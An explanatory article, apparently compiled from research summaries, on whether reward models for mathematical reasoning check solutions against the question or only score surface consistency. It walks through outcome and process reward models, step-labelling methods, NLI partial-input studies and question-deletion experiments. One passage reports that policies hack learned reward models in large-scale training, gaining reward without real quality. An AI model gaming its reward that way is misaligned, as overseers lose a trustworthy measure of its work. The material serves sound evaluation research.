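# Do reward models check reasoning against the problem, or score its surface form?

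## What is a reward model for reasoning, and what is it trained to predict?

A reward model is a model trained to score a proposed solution to a question by how good, or how correct, it is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores to pick the best of several answers from a language model and to train a language model to write better ones. The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy. Most research on reward models for reasoning concerns mathematics, because researchers can use an answer key to check whether a score was right.

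Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that a high score often shows only that a solution is internally consistent, when it should show that the solution answers the question. Part of their evidence is that scores barely changed when they deleted the question. Judging their argument requires knowing how people build these models and what the training rewards.

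### From question and solution to a score

Take a short problem: Maria buys 3 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each, then gives 8 pencils away. How many does she have left? A policy might write any of these:

- **Solution A.** She has 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. After giving 8 away she has 36 − 8 = 28.
- **Solution B.** She has 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. After giving 8 away she has 36 + 8 = 44.
- **Solution C.** She has 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. After giving 8 away she has 48 − 8 = 40.

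Solution A is correct. The mistake in B is visible in B itself, because giving pencils away can't leave someone with more of them. Solution C would be correct if the problem were about 4 boxes, so its mistake can be found only by comparing it with the question.

The reward model receives the text of a question followed by one solution, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers typically build one by taking an existing language model, attaching a small layer that outputs a single number, and training the whole network on labelled solutions (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*).

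Xu and colleagues write the ideal that this number should approximate as

$$r^*(x, y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the solution. For a solution with several steps there is a matching ideal for the first $k$ of them:

$$r^*(x, y_{1:k}) = P(y_{1:k} \text{ is correct} \mid x).$$

Both formulas condition on the question. If "3 boxes" in the question is changed to "4 boxes", the ideal score of Solution C goes from 0 to 1, even though C itself stays the same.

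Nobody can compute the ideal directly, so training relies on examples with a label $z$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The standard penalty, called binary cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\left[\, z \log r + (1 - z)\log(1 - r) \,\right],$$

where $r$ is the score the model gave. Suppose an early version of the model gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.8. With natural logarithms, A costs −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and B costs −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609. Training adjusts the network to bring the total down. If B's score drops to 0.1, its cost drops to 0.105 as well. Confident mistakes are expensive: at a score of 0.99, B would cost 4.605.

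If the model cannot distinguish between the solutions in a group, this loss is lowest when the model gives each one a score equal to the fraction of the group that is correct.

### Outcome models, process models and generative verifiers

An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI described an influential early method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution solely by whether its final answer matched the reference, then trained a model to predict the label. These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are coarse, since a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still gets a 1.

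A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. On Solution B it should give the first step a high score and the second a low one. On Solution C it should give even the first step a low score, because the number 4 does not appear in the question.

Outcome and process reward models (PRMs) differ in their training labels. An outcome model is trained to predict, at each point, whether the finished solution will match the answer key, while a process model is trained to predict whether the steps so far are right. Outcome models can therefore score unfinished solutions too. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues made a prediction after every token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepMind's outcome model in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made one after every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues,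 2025) also describes implicit PRMs, which infer step scores from weaker evidence such as outcomes, without step labels.

Both kinds usually produce the number directly, whereas a generative verifier writes out an assessment before giving its verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) built a model that writes a step-by-step check, then answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes", by default averaged over 32 separately written checks. One of their examples is a real counterpart of Solution C. A man replaces a 60-dollar cable package with one streaming service at 10 dollars and two more that cost 10 dollars *each*, less 20 percent for the bundle. The solution overlooks "each" and prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16. A reward model without written reasoning scored this solution 0.999, and the generative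 verifier scored it 0.0015. This is a single example, chosen to show the method at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often either model makes or catches such mistakes.

### Where step labels come from

The direct way to label steps is to have people read them. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. After cleaning, they had labels for only 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, a dataset called PRM800K. They used labels only up to the first wrong step, and deliberately sent annotators solutions that their best reward model at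 the time had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

Labeling steps by sampling is cheaper than paying people to read them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To estimate it, they cut the solution off after the step, have a language model (the completer) write 8 continuations, and count how many reach the known answer. The soft label is the fraction that do, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

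Sampling measures the chance that a particular completer succeeds from a given step, which can differ from whether the step is valid. The first step of Solution C, "4 × 12 = 48", is false. If 2 of the 8 continuations go back to the question, start over with 3 boxes and reach 28, the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1, so it enters the training data as a good step. On hard problems, a valid first step can get a 0 because the completer is too weak to finish from it. Using a stronger completer changes the labels without changing the validity of the step.

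*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model trained on such labels as closer to reinforcement learning's value model, which forecasts future success, than to a judge of the current step. The problem is worse with policies that go back and correct themselves, because later repairs cause more wrong steps to be labelled "correct", as *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, and labelling roughly a million steps for that study took about 23,000 GPU hours.

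The Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and ran two tests. In best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions, and its choice counts as correct if the final answer is right. In ProcessBench, it has to find the first wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and on those without.

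| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The models' best-of-8 scores differ by less than two points, and none beat a plain majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The gaps are large on finding errors, where the model trained on human labels did best with the least data. But only the two middle rows compare label sources on identical solutions. In those rows, sampled labels hurt mainly on hard problems. The model trained on them scored 19.4 against 39.4 on olympiad problems, but 74.0 against 60.9 on the easy GSM8K problems.

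Best-of-8 misses this because policies often reach right answers through wrong steps, and a test graded on answers gives full credit for choosing such a solution. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8 percent of the errors on average, compared with 38.2 percent for the model trained on human labels.

Newer work tries to make the labels reflect validity again without many human annotators. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions, about 40 percent of their data, for which sampling and a language-model judge located the error in the same place. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for reasoning written in ordinary prose.

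### Combining step scores

A PRM scores each step, so ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Suppose the three steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores to get about 0.34, which is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are treated as independent probabilities. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, 0.40. Xu and colleagues take the last score, 0.90, so the middle step affects the result only to the extent that it lowered the score of the last step.

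The right way to combine step scores depends on the labels. If each score is an estimate of whether that step is valid, one invalid step should give the whole solution a low score, so the product or the minimum is right. If each score is a prediction of eventual success, the last one already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked better for models trained on sampled labels, and the minimum or product worked better for the others.

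After the final step of a solution there is nothing left to sample, so that step's sampled label depends only on whether the answer matches the key. Under the last-step rule, a PRM trained on sampled labels is therefore effectively an outcome model. Using the minimum step score can have the same result, because the lowest score may fall on the final step. In four of the public PRMs that the Qwen team examined, this happened in more than 40 percent of solutions.

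### Choosing answers, training policies, and the competition from answer keys

Best-of-N means sampling N solutions to one question and keeping the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among many solutions per problem and solved 78.2 percent of a 500-problem sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. The PRM's lead over their outcome model widened as N grew. Cobbe and colleagues, however, saw accuracy rise up to about 400 candidates and then fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

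In reinforcement learning, the policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely. Wang and colleagues gave a reward after every step and raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9 to 84.1 percent. With rewards from an outcome model instead, the same policy reached 81.8 percent.

Learned reward models have become much less common for this second use. If the answer is known, a short program can compare it with the policy's answer, so no learned score is needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies hack them in large-scale training (they gain reward without gaining the quality it should measure) and because retraining them takes substantial resources. The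 team kept them for helpfulness and safety, where no answer key exists. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models are now trained with rewards computed from known answers or from tests. The practitioners' handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes it a rule to have a program check the task whenever possible. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using PRM scores as the main reward.

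Answer-checking programs have faults too. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which these programs almost never accepted a wrong mathematical answer but rejected 7 to 14 percent of right ones, often over notation. The programs also don't check the reasoning, and they need the answer in advance, so they can't pick the best solution to a question nobody has solved yet. Learned reward models therefore remain in use in 2026 for that kind of selection and for proofs and open-ended writing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes their use as a source of partial credit alongside sparse answer checks. Some work combines the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a generative reward model on checkable targets before using it to score a policy.

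An answer-checking program doesn't use the question's text, because it relies on an answer key written by someone who read the question. A learned reward model has no answer key, so its score can depend on the question only if the model uses the question's text.

### Why the loss does not settle the matter

A model trained to predict correctness can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with correctness in the training data, so it may not be checking for correctness itself. Imagine 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, and suppose that 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones contain no arithmetic errors. A model that scores every solution 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that ignores the question and checks only the arithmetic can give 45/55 ≈ 0.82 to solutions without errors and 5/45 ≈ 0.11 to the rest, which lowers its average loss to 0.418.

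A model that also caught the 10 wrong solutions with clean arithmetic, like Solution C, would have a lower loss than one that relied on this shortcut. How strongly training pushes the model toward real checking depends on how many such solutions the data contain, and therefore on the mistakes the policy makes. A policy that often miscalculates but seldom misreads the problem will supply very few. Choosing convincing wrong solutions for labelling, as Lightman and colleagues did, is one way to raise the number. Song and colleagues note that the loss hardly constrains the score for solutions unlike anything in the training set.

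Early results were mixed on whether reward models check reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that small verifiers worked well on the output of much larger policies, and suspected that the verifiers relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" more than on thorough checking. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of a model trained only on final answers agreed better with human step labels than with the labels it was trained on. They cautioned that this might be peculiar to their dataset, but it still means that what a reward model learns can be better or worse than its labels.

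Xu and colleagues distinguish *causal correctness* from *structural consistency*. A solution is causally correct if its conclusion follows from the conditions stated in this particular question. It is structurally consistent if its parts agree with one another and with the question's surface form, whether or not the conclusion is right. Solution A has both properties. Solution C has only structural consistency, because its parts fit together and it describes boxes and pencils as the question does, but its conclusion does not follow from a purchase of 3 boxes.

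"Causal" is an awkward word for this. To a statistician, a causal effect is the change in one quantity that results from intervening on another, as when a trial gives a drug to some patients and withholds it from others. Causal correctness is a logical relation between the question and the solution and involves no intervention, so "dependence on the question" would be a plainer name. An experimenter can edit the question and measure the causal effect on the score, but that effect is a property of the reward model and doesn't show whether the solution follows from the question.

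## What would a verifier do that a pattern matcher would not?

When an experimenter edits a question, a reward model may lower the score of an unchanged solution without following any reasoning, just because a number in the solution no longer appears in the question. Only some edits can reveal this shortcut, and experimenters can identify them before running any experiment.

### Three scorers and six tests

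In a new problem, pens cost 4 dollars each, and Ana buys 7 pens and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change does she get? A policy outputs, "7 × 4 = 28. 50 − 28 = 22. Ana gets 22 dollars back."

Imagine three scorers that all give this solution a high score:

- The *form scorer* uses only the way the solution is written. Short equations in a sensible order and a clearly stated answer raise its score, and the question has no effect.
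- The *matching scorer* also compares the two texts. It looks for 7, 4 and 50 in the question, checks that both texts concern the same subject, and checks that the 28 in one equation reappears in the next. It does no arithmetic and does not work out what the question asks.
- The *ideal verifier* checks whether the conclusion follows from the question.

In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the matching scorer responds to structural consistency and the ideal verifier to causal correctness.

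The experimenter can then change one thing at a time. She can remove the question, replace it with one about the speed of a train, or raise the price of a pen to 5 dollars. She can also keep every number the same and add that the last pen is free, so that Ana pays for 6 pens and should get 26 dollars back. Or she can keep the question and change the solution. She can introduce an arithmetic error and carry it through ("7 × 4 = 26. 50 − 26 = 24."), or reword the solution without changing its content ("At 4 dollars each, 7 pens cost 28 dollars, which leaves Ana 22 dollars out of 50.").

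| Test | Correct change | Form scorer | Matching scorer | Ideal verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question removed | unknown | stays high | no definite prediction | no definite prediction |
| Unrelated question | none | stays high | falls | falls |
| Price changed to 5 | 15 | stays high | falls | falls |
| Last pen free | 26 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Error carried through | 22 | stays high | stays high | falls |
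| Solution reworded | 22 | may change | stays high | stays high |

The matching scorer and the ideal verifier differ in only two rows. Making the last pen free doesn't change the numbers or the subject, so the matching scorer detects no error. It also misses the carried-through error, because 26 appears in both equations. If the solution had read "7 × 4 = 28. 50 − 26 = 24", the mismatch between 28 and 26 would have lowered the score. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of error in *The Validation Gap*, a study of how small language models detect mistakes. They call it a consistent error, and in one of their examples, 5 + 8 = 16 is followed by the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples.

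These two tests check different abilities. The matching scorer would catch 7 × 4 = 26 if it had a calculator, because that mistake is visible in the solution alone. The calculator wouldn't help with the free pen, where the scorer has to work out what the question now means. Making the pen free is an answer-changing edit, a small change to the question that makes an unchanged, previously correct solution wrong. Raising the price to 5 is also one, but it is a much weaker test because the solution still contains a 4 that is no longer in the question.

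Xu and colleagues deleted the question, paired solutions with the wrong questions, and replaced the question's numbers with random ones. All three changes belong to the rows where the matching scorer and the ideal verifier behave alike or where there is no definite prediction for either, so no outcome of these tests could favour the ideal verifier over the matching scorer.

A trained reward model may not resemble any of the three. Its score might fall only partway when the pen becomes free, or it might fall just because the word "free" often appears in trick questions. Editing the problem to give Ana a free carrier bag, which leaves the correct change at 22 dollars, would help rule out that second explanation.

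### A definition with a margin

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a formal version of the ideal verifier. A reward model $r$ is a verifier with margin $\delta > 0$ if, for every question $x$, every correct solution $y^+$ and every incorrect solution $y^-$,

$$r(x, y^+) \ge r(x, y^-) + \delta.$$

The matching scorer fails this test on the original pen problem because it gives the same score to the solution ending in 22 and the one ending in 24.

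The definition only ever compares two solutions to the same question, yet it still rules out every scorer that ignores the question. Let $x$ be the original problem and $x'$ the version with the free pen. Let $y$ be the solution ending in 22, and let $y'$ be "6 × 4 = 24. 50 − 24 = 26." A verifier must satisfy both

$$r(x, y) \ge r(x, y') + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad r(x', y') \ge r(x', y) + \delta.$$

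If the question has no effect on the score, $r(x, y) = r(x', y)$ and $r(x, y') = r(x', y')$. Adding the two inequalities then gives $0 \ge 2\delta$, which is impossible for a positive margin. The matching scorer does use the question, but on $x'$ it may well score the wrong solution, $y$, higher, because every quantity that $y$ starts from appears in the question, whereas $y'$ starts from a 6 that does not.

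A trained model is unlikely to satisfy the inequality for every question and solution, but an experimenter can estimate how often it holds and for which kinds of mistake it fails.

### Why deleting the question settles little

Deleting the question looks like the most direct test, since a scorer that needs the question ought to do badly without it. The trouble is that the pen solution restates nearly everything in the question: 7 items at 4 dollars each, and a payment of 50. A scorer that has only $y$ can still estimate how likely $y$ is to be correct. The best possible estimate is the ideal score averaged over the questions that could have led the policy to write that solution:

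$$P(y \text{ is correct} \mid y) = \sum_x P(x \mid y)\, r^*(x, y).$$

Suppose 2 in 100 solutions like this one come from questions the policy misread. Removing the question then lowers the ideal verifier's score from 1 to 0.98. If the figure is 20 in 100, the score drops to 0.80. The size of the drop depends on how often the policy misreads questions and reveals little about the scorer's ability to check. For the solution with 7 × 4 = 26, the ideal verifier can give a score near 0 without the question.

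A large drop would also be hard to interpret. A solution without its problem is an unfamiliar input for a reward model, and that alone may change the score. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, raise this objection to testing any model on partial inputs when it was trained on full ones.

*RCOT* (2023) uses the fact that solutions reveal their questions. A language model reconstructs the problem from its own solution, and comparing the reconstruction with the original shows which conditions the model invented, overlooked or misread. From the solution ending in 22, the method would reconstruct a problem with 7 pens at full price. That problem makes sense on its own, so only a comparison with the original question could show that a free pen is missing.

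Strong language models can sometimes recover a question from its answer options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All of them beat chance by a wide margin, and GPT-5 chose correctly on 55.7 percent of the items from ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written explanations by strategy, and some of the strategies were shallow. Given a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model got the item wrong.

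Often, though, the models guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, when a model did this and chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it chose a wrong one. A written explanation may not reflect what determined the choice, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data. Still, a model that succeeds without seeing the question may be doing a good deal of reasoning.

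### The precedent in natural language inference

Researchers ran into the same difficulty some years earlier in natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, such as "There are animals outdoors". It must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The premise corresponds to the question for a reward model, and the hypothesis corresponds to the solution.

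Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. This is a partial-input test, which measures how well a model does a task when part of the input that should matter is missing. The classifier clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, its accuracy was 69.0 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for guessing the most common label.

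The explanation is that the crowd workers who wrote the data fell into habits when composing one hypothesis per label for each photo caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that contradictions tend to contain words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", and that neutral hypotheses tend to be long and to add a purpose or a cause. A simple text classifier could use these habits to label 67 percent of SNLI hypotheses correctly without the premises.

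Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that receive both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

That inference is shaky. A model that used exactly the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0 on the hard examples by construction. The full-input model's score of 72.7 percent is therefore evidence that it used the premise, even if the cues also helped it. A partial-input test also trains a new model from scratch, so it shows what a model could exploit in the dataset but can't show what a different model, trained on both sentences, has learned.

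### Editing the premise

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested a full-input model directly. They fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa, a language model from about 2019, on complete SNLI examples and another on hypotheses alone. The first scored 0.91 and the second 0.70. The researchers then picked test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a model that counts words and short phrases could already solve. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was.

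One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicts it because the girl is walking an ox through a lush green field. In the edited premise, she sits on an ox that carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer, and their agreement was substantial.

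There were 50 SNLI examples for each direction of change. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the original label and score close to 0. The full-input RoBERTa did much better:

| Original label | Label after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 0.76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 0.76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 0.42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 0.78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 0.90 |
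| Contradiction | Neutral | 0.78 |

The average accuracy is 0.73. Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but the model got only 21 of 50 right on the edits from neutral to entailment. Perhaps the cues in neutral hypotheses are especially hard to override when the new premise supports the hypothesis, although the experiment doesn't test this.

Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The researchers edited the hypothesis and left the extra sentence unchanged. Accuracy was 0.76 when the edit made a weakening sentence strengthen the hypothesis, and 0.75 when it did the reverse.

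Like the free pen example, these edits change the context and keep the judged text fixed. Some of them are probably easier, though, because a model could link "Sahara" with "desert" by association, much as the matching scorer compares numbers. To test for the crudest form of this, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the word-counting model on both sentences of the edited examples. It scored 16 percent on the SNLI part and 24.3 percent on the other, so simple word cues don't explain RoBERTa's success. They claim only that RoBERTa uses the context, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for real inference.

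### Swapping the premise

Elazar and colleagues got a more mixed result from a test that needs no hand-written edits. They kept the hypothesis, replaced the premise with one drawn at random from another example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. A random premise is almost never relevant to the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes neutral, and they used only examples that the model had first labelled something else. They applied the same idea to reading comprehension, paraphrase recognition and questions about images, using ten datasets in all. They left out SNLI because its captions are so similar that only 70 percent of the random pairs they inspected were neutral.

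The results depended heavily on the dataset. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, models fine-tuned for the task changed 97 to 100 percent of their answers. On MultiNLI, a larger, more varied successor to SNLI, they changed 46.9 to 81.8 percent. The lowest figure came from a model that was only 60.9 percent accurate on the ordinary test, so it had hardly learned the task. But the large version of RoBERTa, which was 90.1 percent accurate, kept its answer for about 30 percent of the random premises.

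Partial-input tests were a poor guide to which models would do this. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the researchers trained models on questions paired with irrelevant passages that had the answer inserted at a random place. The best of these models scored 98.5 percent, so a shortcut was available. But models trained on the real passages mostly didn't depend on it, since they changed their answers at least 97.6 percent of the time when given a random passage.

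Ordinary accuracy was no better a guide. GPT-3's accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 53.7 to 77.4 percent when the prompt included nine worked examples, but the share of answers it changed fell from 92.9 to 62.0 percent. Judged by accuracy alone, the examples would have seemed to make the model better at inference.

The researchers also trained the insensitivity away by adding randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to the training data of a model called T5-large. The model then changed 99.7 percent of its answers, up from 71.5 percent, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3 percent. What it learned is less clear, because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, a model can do almost perfectly on their test by checking whether the two sentences share words. The matching scorer in the pen example passes the unrelated-question test in the same way.

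### The same cue, used by some models and not others

Recent work on language-model judges distinguishes more clearly between whether a cue exists and whether a judge uses it. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's builders had inserted an error into each run. As a side effect, the faulty step was the last one with written reasoning in all but one run. A judge could therefore name the right step 99.7 percent of the time by picking the last step that has reasoning, without reading what it says.

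To test whether judges used this cue, Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning about the task, leaving the error in place. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points. Judges that the researchers had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points, after scoring 99.7 to 100 percent before the change, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. The added text alone can't account for much of this drop, since one of the same models lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning.

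The data contained the same cue for every judge, but only those trained on the labels came to depend on it. Reward models also learn from labels, so they are more like the fine-tuned judges, although a cue this strong may be rare in mathematical solutions.

### When a partial-input test finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to treat a dataset as sound because models fail when given only half of each input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with a version of SNLI that has a code word added to each premise and each hypothesis. Together, the two words identify the label: A and B mean entailment, A and F mean contradiction, A and D mean neutral, and six more pairs are assigned labels in the same way. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so it doesn't help a model that receives only one of the sentences. A model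 that receives both can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model was 70.1 percent accurate. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6 percent, and the new model correctly labeled 15 percent of the examples that the old one got wrong. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". Children near a camera are usually smiling in the training data, so the model gave the correct label, contradiction, even though the noun doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

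The matching scorer relies on a pattern of this type, since checking whether the price in the solution also appears in the question requires both texts. If a reward model trained on solutions without questions predicted correctness no better than chance, there would be good reason to think that the form scorer's shortcut doesn't work on that data. But a reward model trained on complete examples could still be a matching scorer, and it would then give a high score to the solution that charges Ana for all 7 pens.

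## What happens to the score when the question is removed, swapped or altered?

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research tested four public reward models for mathematics. Two are PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an ORM and a PRM from the RLHFlow project, have 8 billion parameters each. Three policies wrote the solutions: Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct with 1.5 billion parameters, the same model with 7 billion, and a general-purpose Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion.

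The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 (a 500-problem sample from MATH), OlympiadBench, GaoKao-2023-En (drawn from the Chinese university entrance exam) and Minerva Math (undergraduate-level problems).

Xu and colleagues deleted the question, swapped it or randomised its numbers. They also cut the solution by deleting the first half of its steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

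### How far the scores moved

For each question, a policy wrote 32 solutions. The reward model scored every solution once with the intact input and once with the changed input, and the researchers recorded

$$|r - r'|,$$

where $r$ is the first score and $r'$ the second. They plotted how these differences were distributed on four of the benchmarks.

Of all the changes, deleting the question generally affected the scores least. Swapping the question had a moderate effect and putting random numbers in it had a larger one, with both effects strongest on GSM8K. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed the scores more than deleting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most, particularly on MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

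All of these plots come from one reward model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, scoring solutions by the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. According to the paper's abstract, the findings hold across several architectures, but the only evidence for the other three reward models is a set of best-of-N results, which don't include the random numbers.

### Whether the models still picked good answers

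A change in scores matters for best-of-N only if it changes which solution scores highest. Xu and colleagues therefore computed Spearman's rank correlation between the scores before and after each change. The coefficient is 1 if the candidates stay in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They used the small Skywork PRM again, with 4 to 32 candidates per question from the larger Qwen policy. The order was most stable when they deleted the question and much less stable when they deleted the first half of the steps.

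The correlation also rose with the number of candidates, which Xu and colleagues read as rankings becoming more consistent in larger sets. Some of that rise would occur even if the agreement between the two scorings stayed the same, because the expected Spearman coefficient increases with the number of candidates. For normally distributed scores with a true correlation of 0.8, it is about 0.67 with 4 candidates and 0.77 with 32.

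The table below gives the best-of-N accuracy for all four reward models, averaged over GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. N is the largest value that Xu and colleagues tried with each policy, 16 for Qwen and 8 for Llama.

| Reward model | Policy alone | Question present | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
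| Llama ORM, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

For the 7B Skywork model with swapped questions, the paper prints an average of 64.7, but its four benchmark scores average 64.5.

A reward model earns its place by the accuracy it adds to the policy, so the natural measure is the share of that gain that survives a change. With the question, the Llama ORM adds 10.4 points (35.2 − 24.8). Without it, the ORM adds 7.4, which is 71 percent as much. The same calculation for every row, using unrounded averages, gives:

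| Reward model | Gain kept, question deleted | Gain kept, question swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 83% | 49% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 94% | 3% |
| Llama ORM, 8B | 71% | −8% |
| Llama PRM, 8B | 76% | −20% |

Between 71 and 94 percent of the benefit of best-of-N remains when the question is removed. Three of the four reward models lose nearly all of that benefit, or do slightly worse than the policy alone, when given the wrong question.

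### The argument for consistency

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness". They add that people have overstated how much the score depends on understanding the problem, and that current reward models may be better at ranking answers than at verifying them. They expect these models to do poorly when a problem needs an unfamiliar kind of solution.

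Removing the question had little effect on these models on several benchmarks, although a model that checks solutions against the question should do much worse without it. The models were affected when the question contradicted the solution, either because it was about something else or because its numbers were different. A scorer that detects mismatches would behave this way, because a missing question can't contradict anything. The models also needed the written steps, since their scores changed a great deal when only the final answer was left. A model that solved the problem itself could still have checked that answer against its own.

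### A real verifier could produce the same pattern

But an ideal verifier's score would also change a lot when the numbers are changed, and only a little when the question is deleted, if the policy seldom misreads questions.

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions. Of these, 90 are correct, 6 contain a visible arithmetic error, and 4 misread the question but are otherwise sound, like the solution that bought 4 boxes of pencils instead of 3. With the question, the verifier scores the 90 at 1 and the other 10 at 0. Without the question, it still rejects the 6 with bad arithmetic and gives the other 94 a score of 90/94 ≈ 0.957. The average absolute change is then

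$$\frac{90 \times 0.043 + 4 \times 0.957}{100} \approx 0.08.$$

If the question is restored but its numbers are changed so that all 100 solutions are wrong, the 90 originally correct solutions drop from 1 to 0 and the other 10 stay at 0, for an average change of 0.90. The scores of a verifier that checks every solution against its question would therefore change more than ten times as much when the numbers are altered as when the question is missing.

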